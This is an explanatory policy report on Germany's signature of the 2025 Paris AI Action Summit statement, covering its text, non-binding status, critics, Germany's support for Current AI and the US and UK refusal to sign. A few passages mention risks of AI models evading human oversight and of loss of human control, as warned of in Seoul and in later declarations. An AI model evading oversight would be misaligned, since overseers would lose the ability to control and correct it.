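# Germany's signature of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit declaration

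## What does the Paris Statement say, and what does it ask of those who sign?

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit closed with a short declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet ("the Statement"). Germany signed it, along with China, the European Union and more than 50 other countries. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, as the German press agency dpa reported in MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025).

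Germany, the US and the UK had all signed the same texts at the two earlier summits in the series. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including Germany, the US, the UK and China. It covers the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories wrote that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

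At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Both texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but rejoined the signatories for the Paris text, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The ministers in Seoul warned specifically of models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and of models that could evade human oversight. They planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

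The Paris summit had a wider agenda than the British one. It brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while the British had capped attendance at 100, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI for public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance.

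### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The Élysée, the French president's office, released the final text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February. The first two of its six numbered paragraphs are mostly preamble. In them, the signatories present the summit as a step towards narrowing digital divides, or gaps in access to digital technology. They say each country must own its "transition strategies" and stress the need to help developing countries build AI capacity.

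Paragraph 3 holds most of the substance. After a nod to existing work at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere, the signatories affirm six priorities:

- wider access to AI, so as to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- conditions in which AI innovation can thrive without the market becoming concentrated;
- uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth;
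- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet;
- closer international cooperation on governance.

Three actions are meant to deliver on these. The most concrete is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which "founding members" launched at the summit under the name Current AI. It is meant to support digital public goods (data, tools and software that anyone may use) and to help with computing power, audits and training, among other things. A footnote lists nine founding members, including Germany, so the other signatories took on no role in the platform by signing. The statement's paragraph on the platform gives no budget or timetable. In a note attached to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), Italy reserved its decision on joining because too few details were available.

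The signatories record that they discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and they welcome an observatory on the subject at the International Energy Agency. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, announced that the agency would open the observatory on 10 April 2025 and gather data on AI's electricity needs, Climate Action reported. The signatories also recognise a need for better knowledge of how AI affects employment, and they look to a network of observatories to supply it. The Australian Government, which joined the network, describes it as a voluntary platform for dialogue, exchanging knowledge and building capacity.

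In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories call for a "global reflection" on issues including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirm a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a UN General Assembly text, to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel now exists, and Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* records the UN event that launched it.

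Paragraph 5 covers trust and safety in three sentences. The signatories state that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They also promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the Statement. Paragraph 6 lists upcoming events, such as a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand.

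A footnote to the title restricts the Statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", which it describes as in line with the approach of previous summits. The Bletchley Declaration has no such clause, and the Seoul texts come closest with their repeated references to "commercially" or "publicly available" systems. The footnote therefore probably reflects how diplomats understood the earlier meetings more than what they had written down. Because of this restriction, a signatory can build AI for choosing military targets without acting contrary to the Statement. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that governments at the summit also had before them a separate text on military AI, which favoured human oversight in warfare and restrictions on fully autonomous weapons. In paragraph 4 of the Statement, however, the signatories mention respect for humanitarian law, which is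 an odd inclusion in a document about civil uses because it is mainly the law of armed conflict.

### What a signatory could break

The Statement has no clause on its own legal status. In November 2024, the European Commission told the EU's member states that any summit statements would be a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Such an instrument is a political text in which governments state their intentions without taking on legal duties.

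In the view of Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the UN's International Law Commission, such agreements are non-binding under international law because they are political or fall under the parties' domestic law, not because nobody can bring a claim over them. People often confuse the two. Plenty of treaties have no court attached, and a state that violates one still acts unlawfully. A state that ignored the Paris Statement would break no law, though other governments could accuse it of going back on its word. General guidance on such texts is still being developed. Fife (2026), who chaired the Commission's drafting committee, presented five provisional draft conclusions on them in June 2026.

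Although a political promise can be precise enough for someone to show that a government broke it, very little in the Statement is. A good part of it reports things already done: founding members launched a platform, participants discussed energy, and signatories identified priorities. No later conduct can violate these sentences. Most of the rest consists of aims. The six priorities have no figures or dates, and no government is responsible for any one of them. Two governments could follow opposite policies on market concentration, for example, and both plausibly claim to be pursuing the third priority.

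The Paris Statement uses "we will" only once, in paragraph 5, where the signatories promise to "keep addressing" one kind of risk and "continue" work on transparency. Almost any activity on either subject would satisfy that promise.

The commitment on the UN dialogue and panel comes closest to being testable, because anyone can check whether the two bodies exist. But it is a collective commitment, and it predates the summit. A signatory that openly worked against the panel at the UN would contradict its signature, and it is hard to find another clause that a single state could breach so clearly. The Statement includes no duty to report on progress and no date for a review. A country that already backed the Global Digital Compact could sign with almost no change in policy.

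### A late change to paragraph 4

The EU has formal procedures even for texts without legal force. In 2016 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Council, where the member states' governments sit, has a say when the Union negotiates and agrees such texts. The Council's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017) sets out the background. These procedures leave records, including a draft of the Statement from the week before, which can be compared with the final version.

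That draft is in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February. It matches the final version almost word for word. The organisers filled in the number of participating countries, which the draft had left as "XX". They also added the footnote listing the nine founding members and another linking the "multistakeholder dialogues" of paragraph 4 to the World Summit on the Information Society, an older UN process.

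The only substantive change from the draft is to a sentence in the middle of paragraph 4. In the draft, the signatories declared, "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the final text, they "take notes of efforts and discussions" in the international forums that examine AI governance. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same wording. The EU's member states completed their approval on 6 February, so they voted before this sentence was changed.

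Neither version includes a reason for the change. The draft sentence presented a shared, though unfinished, map of who governs what, which could have become a starting point for dividing up the work of governing AI. The replacement does not commit signatories to the view that such a map exists or would be useful. A plausible explanation is that some government did not want the summit to take on that role, but this cannot be confirmed from the wording alone. The change made little practical difference, since the original sentence imposed no obligation either.

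### Criticism over severe risks

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that Anthropic published. He wanted international talks to deal more fully with the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with the dangers of powerful systems acting autonomously. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had adopted voluntarily, and to make these risks easier to measure, including through outside evaluators. In the Paris Statement, governments only "note" the voluntary commitments.

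Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote on X that the science shows major risks which leaders need to take "much more seriously", and that the summit had missed its chance to do so (quoted in Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Bengio had led the International AI Safety Report, published about a week before the summit. The Seoul ministers had said they looked forward to its publication ahead of Paris, but the Statement does not mention it, as the researcher Ali Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Its president, Max Tegmark, spoke of "appeasing words that lack substance" in comments to Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*.

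The wording supports these critics on their main point. CSIS slightly overstates it when it says the concept of AI safety seems to have disappeared from the summit's official documents, because the Statement uses both "safe" and "safety". But the Statement does not describe what could go wrong on a large scale. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, or the thresholds for which the Seoul ministers had meant to have proposals by then. Legal force does not explain why it differs from the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, since those were political texts too.

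Other critics were less concerned with catastrophe. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms" already visible to researchers, or the unequal position of smaller countries and companies. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique blamed the drafting process, because a text that so many countries can all accept is often weak. Disagreement among governments is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, since the US and China had both accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm at Bletchley. The hosts of the Paris summit had also chosen to focus on a different subject.

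The organisers had made the same case beforehand in the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They credited Bletchley with starting work on a scientific consensus, argued that the time had come for open technical solutions and common standards, and called safety and security "central to trust". In French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'*, Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, wanted everything possible done both to mitigate the risks and to steer AI towards good outcomes. These arguments are a reasonable defence of a wider agenda, but they defend the Statement less well, because the same press kit had promised that summit "deliverables" would cover the serious risks of malicious use. Some safety work took place outside the Statement. The Australian Government describes a "Trust in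 AI" track on the safety report and the companies' commitments, and a meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes during the summit. The EU is a member of that network, but Germany is not a member in its own right.

Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* argues more bluntly that "AI safety" had always been a malleable term that let policymakers avoid either endorsing or dismissing fears of human extinction. Tasioulas and colleagues still thought, however, that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end.

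## How did Germany come to sign, and what did its government say and do about it?

As an EU member, Germany voted to let the European Commission endorse the Statement on behalf of the Union. It then signed in its own name in Paris.

### The vote in the Council

The member states voted by written procedure, in which governments send in their votes without meeting. The Council of the EU opened the procedure on 5 February 2025, extended it twice and closed it at 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Every delegation voted in favour.

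The Council's notice gives the result but no country's reasons. Only Italy attached a statement, which concerned the AI platform, so Germany allowed the text to pass without recording a reservation. The two extensions suggest that at least one government wanted more time, but there is no sign that it was Germany.

The vote decided only what the Commission could do for the Union. It did not commit Germany to sign separately, although the German government would have found it awkward to reject the text five days after approving it. The text Germany signed differed slightly from the one it had approved because of the late change to paragraph 4.

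### Why the counts of signatories differ

News reports differed on how many countries had signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58, TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gives 61, and MIA gives "around 60". HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, but that figure includes signatories that are not countries, such as the European Union.

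Most of the confusion arises because governments published more than one list. The Canadian Prime Minister's list and the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), have the same 58 countries. A version on the Icelandic government's website has 61, with six added and South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican missing. Both the Canadian and Icelandic lists also include the EU and the African Union Commission.

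Another version, an English text that the Élysée dated 11 February, has 58 country entries but only 57 different countries, because Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing. It also lists 15 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the European consumer group BEUC. The duplicate suggests that somebody compiled the list in a hurry. None of these versions gives a total of 64, so HCAMag may have used a different one.

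Germany is on every list of signatories. The English text with the duplicate effectively lists it twice, once by name and once in the row "European Commission (and the 27 member states)".

All 27 EU states are on both the Canadian and the Icelandic lists of signatories, as is every member of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, except the US and the UK. Signing was normal for an EU government, and even one with no strong feelings about the Statement would most likely have signed it. The signature is therefore very weak evidence of a distinctly German position. German officials may have helped to shape the common European line, but this can't be determined from the vote or the lists. Germany's founding membership of the AI platform is better evidence of a national choice, since only four EU states took that role.

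### What Scholz and the ministries said

Chancellor Olaf Scholz represented Germany at the summit, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *AI meets public administration* (2025). His recorded remarks, made before he joined the conference, were about money. They come from a dpa report of 10 February, which European Newsroom published in English translation.

Scholz called for more investment in AI and said Europe had enough capital to invest hundreds of billions of euros, as in the United States. He did not see research as the problem, describing Germany as a world leader in it and pointing out that many people who had worked on well-known AI models had studied, taught or done research at German universities. He thought the priority now was a private capital market that could help successful AI companies grow. More than 60 European companies, including Siemens, Volkswagen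 and Deutsche Bank, had just presented a joint AI initiative at the summit, and more than 20 investors had earmarked €150 billion for AI projects in Europe over five years.

Scholz is not known to have commented on the Statement itself, although he may have done so at a press conference. His comments on investment are compatible with the signatories' stated wish for AI innovation to thrive, but he could have made them even if Germany had refused to sign.

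Scholz was also close to the end of his time in office. His coalition had collapsed in November 2024, and Germans elected a new parliament on 23 February 2025, twelve days after the summit. Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU became chancellor that May, so the government that signed the Statement had little time to act on it. The election campaign probably also gave Scholz more reason to talk about investment than about a diplomatic text.

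Two German ministries published accounts of the summit, and neither mentions the Statement. Three days after the signing, the interior ministry, then responsible for much of the government's digital policy, reported that it had worked with international partners from 6 to 11 February on joint standards for AI "in the interest of progress and the public good". It also reported that the leaders' meetings had identified European solutions as a priority.

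Most of the ministry's account is about a hackathon, a short programming contest, with more than 100 participants from France, Germany, Canada and the UK. Staff from the interior ministry, the federal IT centre and the development ministry worked there on a prototype called TrustRelease. It uses language models to check whether a document contains personal or other sensitive information, which helps officials decide whether to release it, a decision they regularly face under Germany's Freedom of Information Act. The team published the source code for reuse. TrustRelease is a small example of what the signatories called public-interest AI, though the team built it before the leaders signed the declaration.

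The development ministry (BMZ) came closest to the language of the Statement. Its *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) warned about deepfakes, AI's energy use and the risk that developing countries would fall further behind. Bärbel Kofler, the ministry's parliamentary state secretary (a junior minister), spoke at an event it held with the UN Development Programme. She called AI "a common project for all of humanity" and wanted to shape it on equal terms with partners in the Global South.

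The ministry was particularly concerned about language. It wrote that developers train most AI models almost exclusively in English or Mandarin, which leaves out thousands of other languages. It welcomed a $10 million investment in AI for African languages, whose funders included the Gates Foundation and the governments of Canada and the UK. The UK helped fund this work even though it had refused to sign the Statement, which includes linguistic diversity in its paragraph on governance.

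### The argument over the EU AI Act

The Statement had no legal force, but Germany was already subject to the EU AI Act, which sets binding rules for AI across the Union. German politicians were arguing about the Act during the summit. In the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025), published on the summit's first day, the liberal party's parliamentary leader, Christian Dürr, warned that Germany was strangling itself with bureaucracy while the US and China invested billions. He wanted the Act revised because, he said, it slowed things down in the wrong place. The FDP had left Scholz's coalition three months earlier, so Dürr was not speaking for the government.

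A government could adopt Dürr's position without going back on the Statement. The text does not name the AI Act, and its priorities are broad enough that both defenders and critics of the Act can cite them. Merz's government could likewise ease the Act without contradicting the Statement, although easing it would matter far more to companies and users in Germany than the signature.

### The Hamburg Declaration and the India summit

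The clearest German follow-up came from the development ministry (BMZ). Kofler's speech in Paris was titled "Towards the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the SDGs". The SDGs are the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which the Paris signatories also promised to advance. The ministry planned to have the Hamburg declaration adopted at a conference there in June 2025, with support from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. According to BMZ's *No one can do it alone*, the ministry, UNDP and 50 partners adopted it that year.

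The ministry's message, which it had described in advance, was that AI should be a shared global resource, equally accessible to all and not the privilege of a few states or technology companies. This closely fits the Statement's aim of reducing digital divides, but it is hard to credit the Statement with causing it. The ministry was already preparing the Hamburg text when leaders met in Paris, and its main AI programme, FAIR Forward, has supported open data and technology for under-represented African and Asian languages since 2019. Germany seems to have signed a text that matched what one of its ministries was already doing.

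The same ministry took part in the next summit in the series, which India hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Kofler, who had kept her post under Merz, represented it there. She argued that AI can only be fair if it understands all languages, and she praised a policy paper on open-source AI in India. On a panel about the Hamburg Declaration, she called for investment in infrastructure and skills. The ministry also presented NegotiateCOP, a tool that helps small delegations at climate talks compare their positions with other countries' and find possible compromises.

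All of this is consistent with the Statement and shows that the development ministry's approach continued after the change of chancellor. The ministry's account of the trip does not cover the summit's closing declaration, so it does not show whether Germany endorsed one.

### A harder line on safety in 2026

On 22 September, taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that Merz and 17 other heads of state and government had signed an appeal for AI regulation. They called for binding standards and rules to keep AI under human control, which the Statement had left out.

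Four days later at the United Nations, Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul criticised AI companies' voluntary commitments. ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that he wanted models to be tested before release and companies to be required to report security flaws. In Paris, Germany and other governments had merely noted such voluntary commitments.

Germany has also set up an AI safety institute, DE-AISI. Under an agreement signed at a joint French-German cabinet meeting, DE-AISI and its French counterpart, INESIA, will cooperate with ministries in both countries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*.

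These steps are compatible with the Statement's call for safe AI and international cooperation, but they go well beyond it. The tone also differs slightly. The Paris organisers wanted to involve as many countries as possible, including China. At the German government's Digital Summit on 2 November 2026, Merz spoke of German autonomy and cooperation with "like-minded" partners, according to Euronews' *Merz* (2026). But one phrase in a speech is weak evidence of a change in policy.

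Surprisingly, then, Germany was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched a week later, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but not Germany. The text remained open to new signatories, so Germany may have joined later.

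The content of the Paris Call is close to what Wadephul had asked for. It covers independent evaluation of the most capable models and the reporting of serious incidents. It also names the risks that critics said were missing from the 2025 Statement, such as the use of AI for weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. Its signatories cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as groundwork, which is probably the appeal Merz had signed in September.

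EU membership cannot fully explain why Germany did not sign the Paris Call, because three EU states did. Merz's absence from the meeting may be part of the reason. Macron held it by video, and the Élysée's list of participants, as reported by BÖRSE ONLINE, included leaders from eight other countries but neither Merz nor any EU representative. The news agency dpa-AFX, which wrote the report, asked whether the initiative was bypassing the EU. The German government may also have seen little point in another voluntary text after calling for binding standards. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the document contained no shared limits on risk. No German statement supports either explanation, and the government's other actions that autumn make it unlikely that it opposed the aims of the Paris Call.

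## What did Germany's backing of Current AI amount to?

Germany gave Current AI political support, but no German payment to the organisation is publicly known. This support still distinguished Germany more than signing the Statement did, because the only other EU states among the platform's founding members were Finland, France and Slovenia.

### How Current AI works

Current AI is a non-profit partnership that raises money from governments, foundations and companies to fund public-interest AI, meaning open and accountable data, tools and systems that serve the public. Its founder, Martin Tisné, also heads the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, reports that Tisné was also France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit, and describes France as the primary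 government behind the project.

The organisation launched on 11 February 2025, the day the summit closed, and announced $400 million. Its press release, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), sets out three areas of work:

- data: wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education;
- openness: open standards and tools that keep AI accessible and adaptable;
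- accountability: transparency, auditing and public engagement.

Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public-interest AI was data, not computing power. Much of the data that could help cure cancer, for example, is not on the internet. Governments often hold such datasets and can create others that companies cannot, though Tisné said they would have to protect people's privacy. He also wanted to fund small models for specific tasks, which use less energy and are easier to deploy safely. President Macron's emphasis was different in the press release, where he promised partners access to computing power as well as data.

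Current AI called the $400 million an "investment" and Kahn called it an "endowment", which suggests money already received. Lomas called it "pledges" in *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building*. That is probably the most accurate word, because journalists were still writing about "commitments" in July 2026.

The long-term target is $2.5 billion over five years. Lomas took this to be on top of the first $400 million. But *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, from the MacArthur Foundation, one of the main funders, gives $2.5 billion as the total. So does a second version of Current AI's press release, sent through PR Newswire.

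### The platform and the Paris Charter

Current AI, named in the press release, is almost certainly the same initiative as the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, named in the Statement, though neither document uses both names. The two date from the same summit, have nearly identical lists of countries, and cover data, openness and auditing.

The Statement's founding members are all governments, while Current AI's "core partners" are the French government, Google, Salesforce, the AI Collaborative and three American foundations. The two lists give different impressions of who is in charge.

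A third text, *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), helps to connect the two. Ten countries endorsed it on 11 February: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. They supported the creation of "a global initiative for AI in the public interest" and called themselves "country partners", the label Current AI also gave the governments behind it.

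The Charter's reasoning is close to Tisné's. The endorsers describe high-quality data as the main bottleneck and favour smaller models that meet the needs of particular communities. They also want an alternative to "existing market concentration". That aim is slightly awkward because the initiative takes money from Google.

The Charter goes further on harm than the Statement does. It says that the benefits of technology typically go to the most advantaged people, while the harms too often fall on the most disadvantaged. It also says that nobody should develop or deploy AI in areas where it is incompatible with international human rights law. The Statement mentions respect for human rights law only as one topic for a "global reflection".

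The endorsers commit to upholding the Charter's values, which include openness, accountability and public participation. They also promise that by 30 June 2025 they will identify their contributions to the initiative and agree on shared objectives in selected areas.

This deadline makes the Charter only slightly easier to test than the Statement. The Charter sets no minimum contribution and does not require anyone to publish what they offered, and a government could presumably offer data or expertise instead of money. It looks like another non-binding instrument because it has no clause on ratification or entry into force, although Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* classifies it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", which might suggest a treaty.

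The deadline fell less than two months after Friedrich Merz became chancellor, so naming a German contribution was left to a government that had not endorsed the Charter. It is unclear whether Merz's government named one.

### Why the counts of governments vary

Depending on the document, eight, nine or ten governments backed the initiative. The ten countries that endorsed the Charter make a useful baseline.

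| Document | Governments | Difference from the Charter's ten |
|---|---|---|
| *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* | 10 | None |
| Footnote to the Statement (Élysée) | 9 | No Switzerland |
| List of country partners (Current AI) | 9 | No India |
| Text of the same press release | 8 | Probably no India, with France counted separately |
| PR Newswire version (Current AI) | 10 | Probably none |

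The figure of eight makes sense if it excludes France, which the release had already mentioned as a main investor. Kahn also counted France plus eight other countries. The PR Newswire version's figure of ten most likely comes from the Charter, though that version has no full list to check it against.

It is harder to explain why India and Switzerland each appear on only one of the two lists. India co-chaired the summit and endorsed the Charter, so it is unlikely to have opposed the idea. The organisers may have been collecting names until the last moment. These differences don't affect Germany, which is on every full list and is named in both versions of the press release.

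### Did Germany pay?

The best evidence for a German payment is a report by the news agency AFP, which the Inquirer published as *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025). AFP wrote that, according to Current AI, the $400 million would come from governments including France, Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria, and from companies and philanthropic organisations.

The press release is less clear. It attributes the $400 million to the French government, the AI Collaborative and unnamed "other leading governments", among others. A separate paragraph says that eight governments, including Chile, Finland, Germany and Nigeria, had "committed to supporting the partnership and promoting AI in the public interest". AFP listed the same four countries after France, so it may have combined the passage about funding with the one about support. However, AFP was working from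 a statement that Current AI had issued on 9 February, which may have been more explicit.

Several details in the press release are evidence against a substantial German payment. It lists France twice, as a country partner and as a core partner, but Germany only as a country partner. It gives no sum for Germany or any other government. The further funders it names are Google, Salesforce and two foundations.

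A later article, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (July 2026), is consistent with this. It reports that the French government provided €100 million to start Current AI, and it names no other government as a funder. The other funders it lists are the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google's AI company DeepMind.

The German development ministry (BMZ) does not mention Current AI in its report on the summit, although it would have been an obvious source of funds because Current AI's interest in local languages and open data matches the ministry's work. The report does mention that organisers chose KIEZ, the ministry's AI tool for development staff, as one of eight presentations from more than 500 applications. If the ministry had just put money into a global AI fund launched at the same event, it would probably have said so.

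Another ministry could still have paid, or Germany could have contributed later. The federal budget or a government answer to a parliamentary question might show whether either happened. Until such a record is found, it is safest to treat Germany's backing as political rather than financial support.

German money may reach similar projects by another route. The development ministry is one of the funders that convened the AI4D Funders Collaborative, a partnership that supports AI in poorer countries. The Collaborative was behind the $10 million for African languages that the ministry welcomed in Paris. Current AI announced at its launch that it would work closely with the Collaborative, but the two are separate bodies, so a German contribution to the Collaborative would not be a contribution to Current AI.

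Current AI also had some private German support. Jonas Andrulis, then the head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, was one of its 11 "champions", industry figures who signed an open letter supporting it. No German company or foundation was among its core partners or its listed "supporters", which included the AI company Hugging Face and the grocery delivery firm Instacart.

### Why Italy held back

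Italy was more cautious than Germany. In its note to the Council of the EU, it put off deciding whether to join the platform because it had too few details.

This was a fair complaint. The draft that the Council of the EU sent to national delegations had only two sentences on the platform. They covered its general aims and the kinds of projects it would support, but not its budget, who its founding members were, how it would make decisions or what members would have to do.

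Germany must have decided at around the same time, because Current AI was already naming it as a backer on 9 February. Perhaps the French government had told German officials more in private, or perhaps Germany knew no more than Italy and was less worried about how little it knew. If membership cost nothing, joining early carried little risk for Germany, though Italy also lost little by waiting.

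That also limits what can be read into Germany's choice. Joining set Germany apart from 23 other EU states, but it is not clear how many of them France had asked to join. The founding members included three African countries, Chile and India. Tisné told Kahn that countries other than the US and China had more in common than they might think. Germany's membership suggests that it was willing to be publicly associated with this idea, but does not show how much the government was prepared to spend on it.

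### What Current AI has done since

Current AI took more than a year to hand out its first grants. According to The Next Web, it gave $3.2 million to four organisations in June 2026. They work in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, and their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI systems, and offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory.

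Current AI has also helped to build two products. One is Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI developed it with the Indian government's language unit and made the design open for others to build on. Yet India is the only founding member missing from Current AI's list of country partners, so the list is a poor guide to how closely a government works with the organisation.

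The other product is Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks. Each supplied a part, such as a model, safety tools or computing power. Current AI has also agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build open AI technology for the Japanese language and for communities in the Global South.

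The obvious criticism of Current AI is its small size. The first grants came to less than 1% of the $400 million. In July 2026, more than a quarter of the way through its five-year period, total commitments were only a little above $400 million, so Current AI seems to have raised little new money since its launch. Even the full amount would be modest by industry standards. Lomas pointed out that Macron had just announced private AI investment worth around $112 billion.

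Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, rejects this way of measuring it. "Scale is not always the measure," Bdeir said. "That is the Big Tech paradigm." This is a reasonable answer for some of the work, because a good dataset for a neglected language can be useful to its speakers without costing much, and large companies have less reason to pay for it.

That answer is weaker for Current AI's larger ambition, which Bdeir describes as a free "public alternative" to commercial AI, comparable to the World Wide Web. Such an alternative would have to compete with companies that spend far more and sometimes give their own models away. The organisation also chose a target of $2.5 billion, which suggests its founders thought scale mattered. It would need roughly another $2 billion to reach that target, and some of this would presumably have to come from governments other than France.

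## Why did the United States and the United Kingdom refuse what Germany signed?

Law Gazette reported soon after the summit that the US had declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign, and no official explanation is known to have followed. Most accounts infer the American reasons from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which attacked heavy regulation of AI. The British government did explain its refusal. It found the Statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, which is close to the opposite of Vance's complaint.

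### Vance's speech

Vance told the leaders in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he thought conferences on new technology were often too risk-averse, and that AI called for the opposite attitude.

Vance's warning about "excessive regulation" was partly an argument about competition. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, arguing that small firms must pay endless compliance costs or risk huge fines, and that some block European users instead. He also criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. He said that protecting a child from a predator was very different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government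 considers misinformation.

Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that help AI develop, so he did not reject international rules altogether. He also promised a level playing field for large and small companies and growth that would benefit workers. The Paris signatories had similar aims on market concentration and jobs. His criticism applies much better to EU law, which binds Germany whatever it signs in Paris, than to the Statement, which imposes no rules.

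Vance also warned against depending on technology from "authoritarian regimes", in a passage quoted at length in The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. He compared AI to subsidised CCTV and 5G equipment, which is cheap to buy but can give a hostile government a way into a country's information systems. He said that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but Hallam (2025) noted in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had made a new model freely available the month before the summit, and that shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 17% as a result.

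The risk is real for any country that runs public services on foreign technology. But it is not obviously a reason to reject the Statement, because signing did not require anyone to buy Chinese products. Some Europeans could also apply the argument to American technology, since Vance promised in the same speech that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the US with American chips.

The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li called Vance's speech the most forceful on AI's opportunities that she had heard from a head of state in more than a decade. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data found it "confused". She told Computer Weekly that Vance had championed new competitors and a voice for workers, both of which needed regulation. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* argues instead that if the US puts its own interests first, it should accept that other countries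 will do the same, including when they regulate speech.

### What US officials reportedly disliked

News reports gave more specific reasons. Politico, as cited in heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, reported that the US objected to phrases calling for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. A Times article, copied in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, adds that the US had pushed to remove such language. Both words are in the Statement's title, so removing them would have been more than a small edit.

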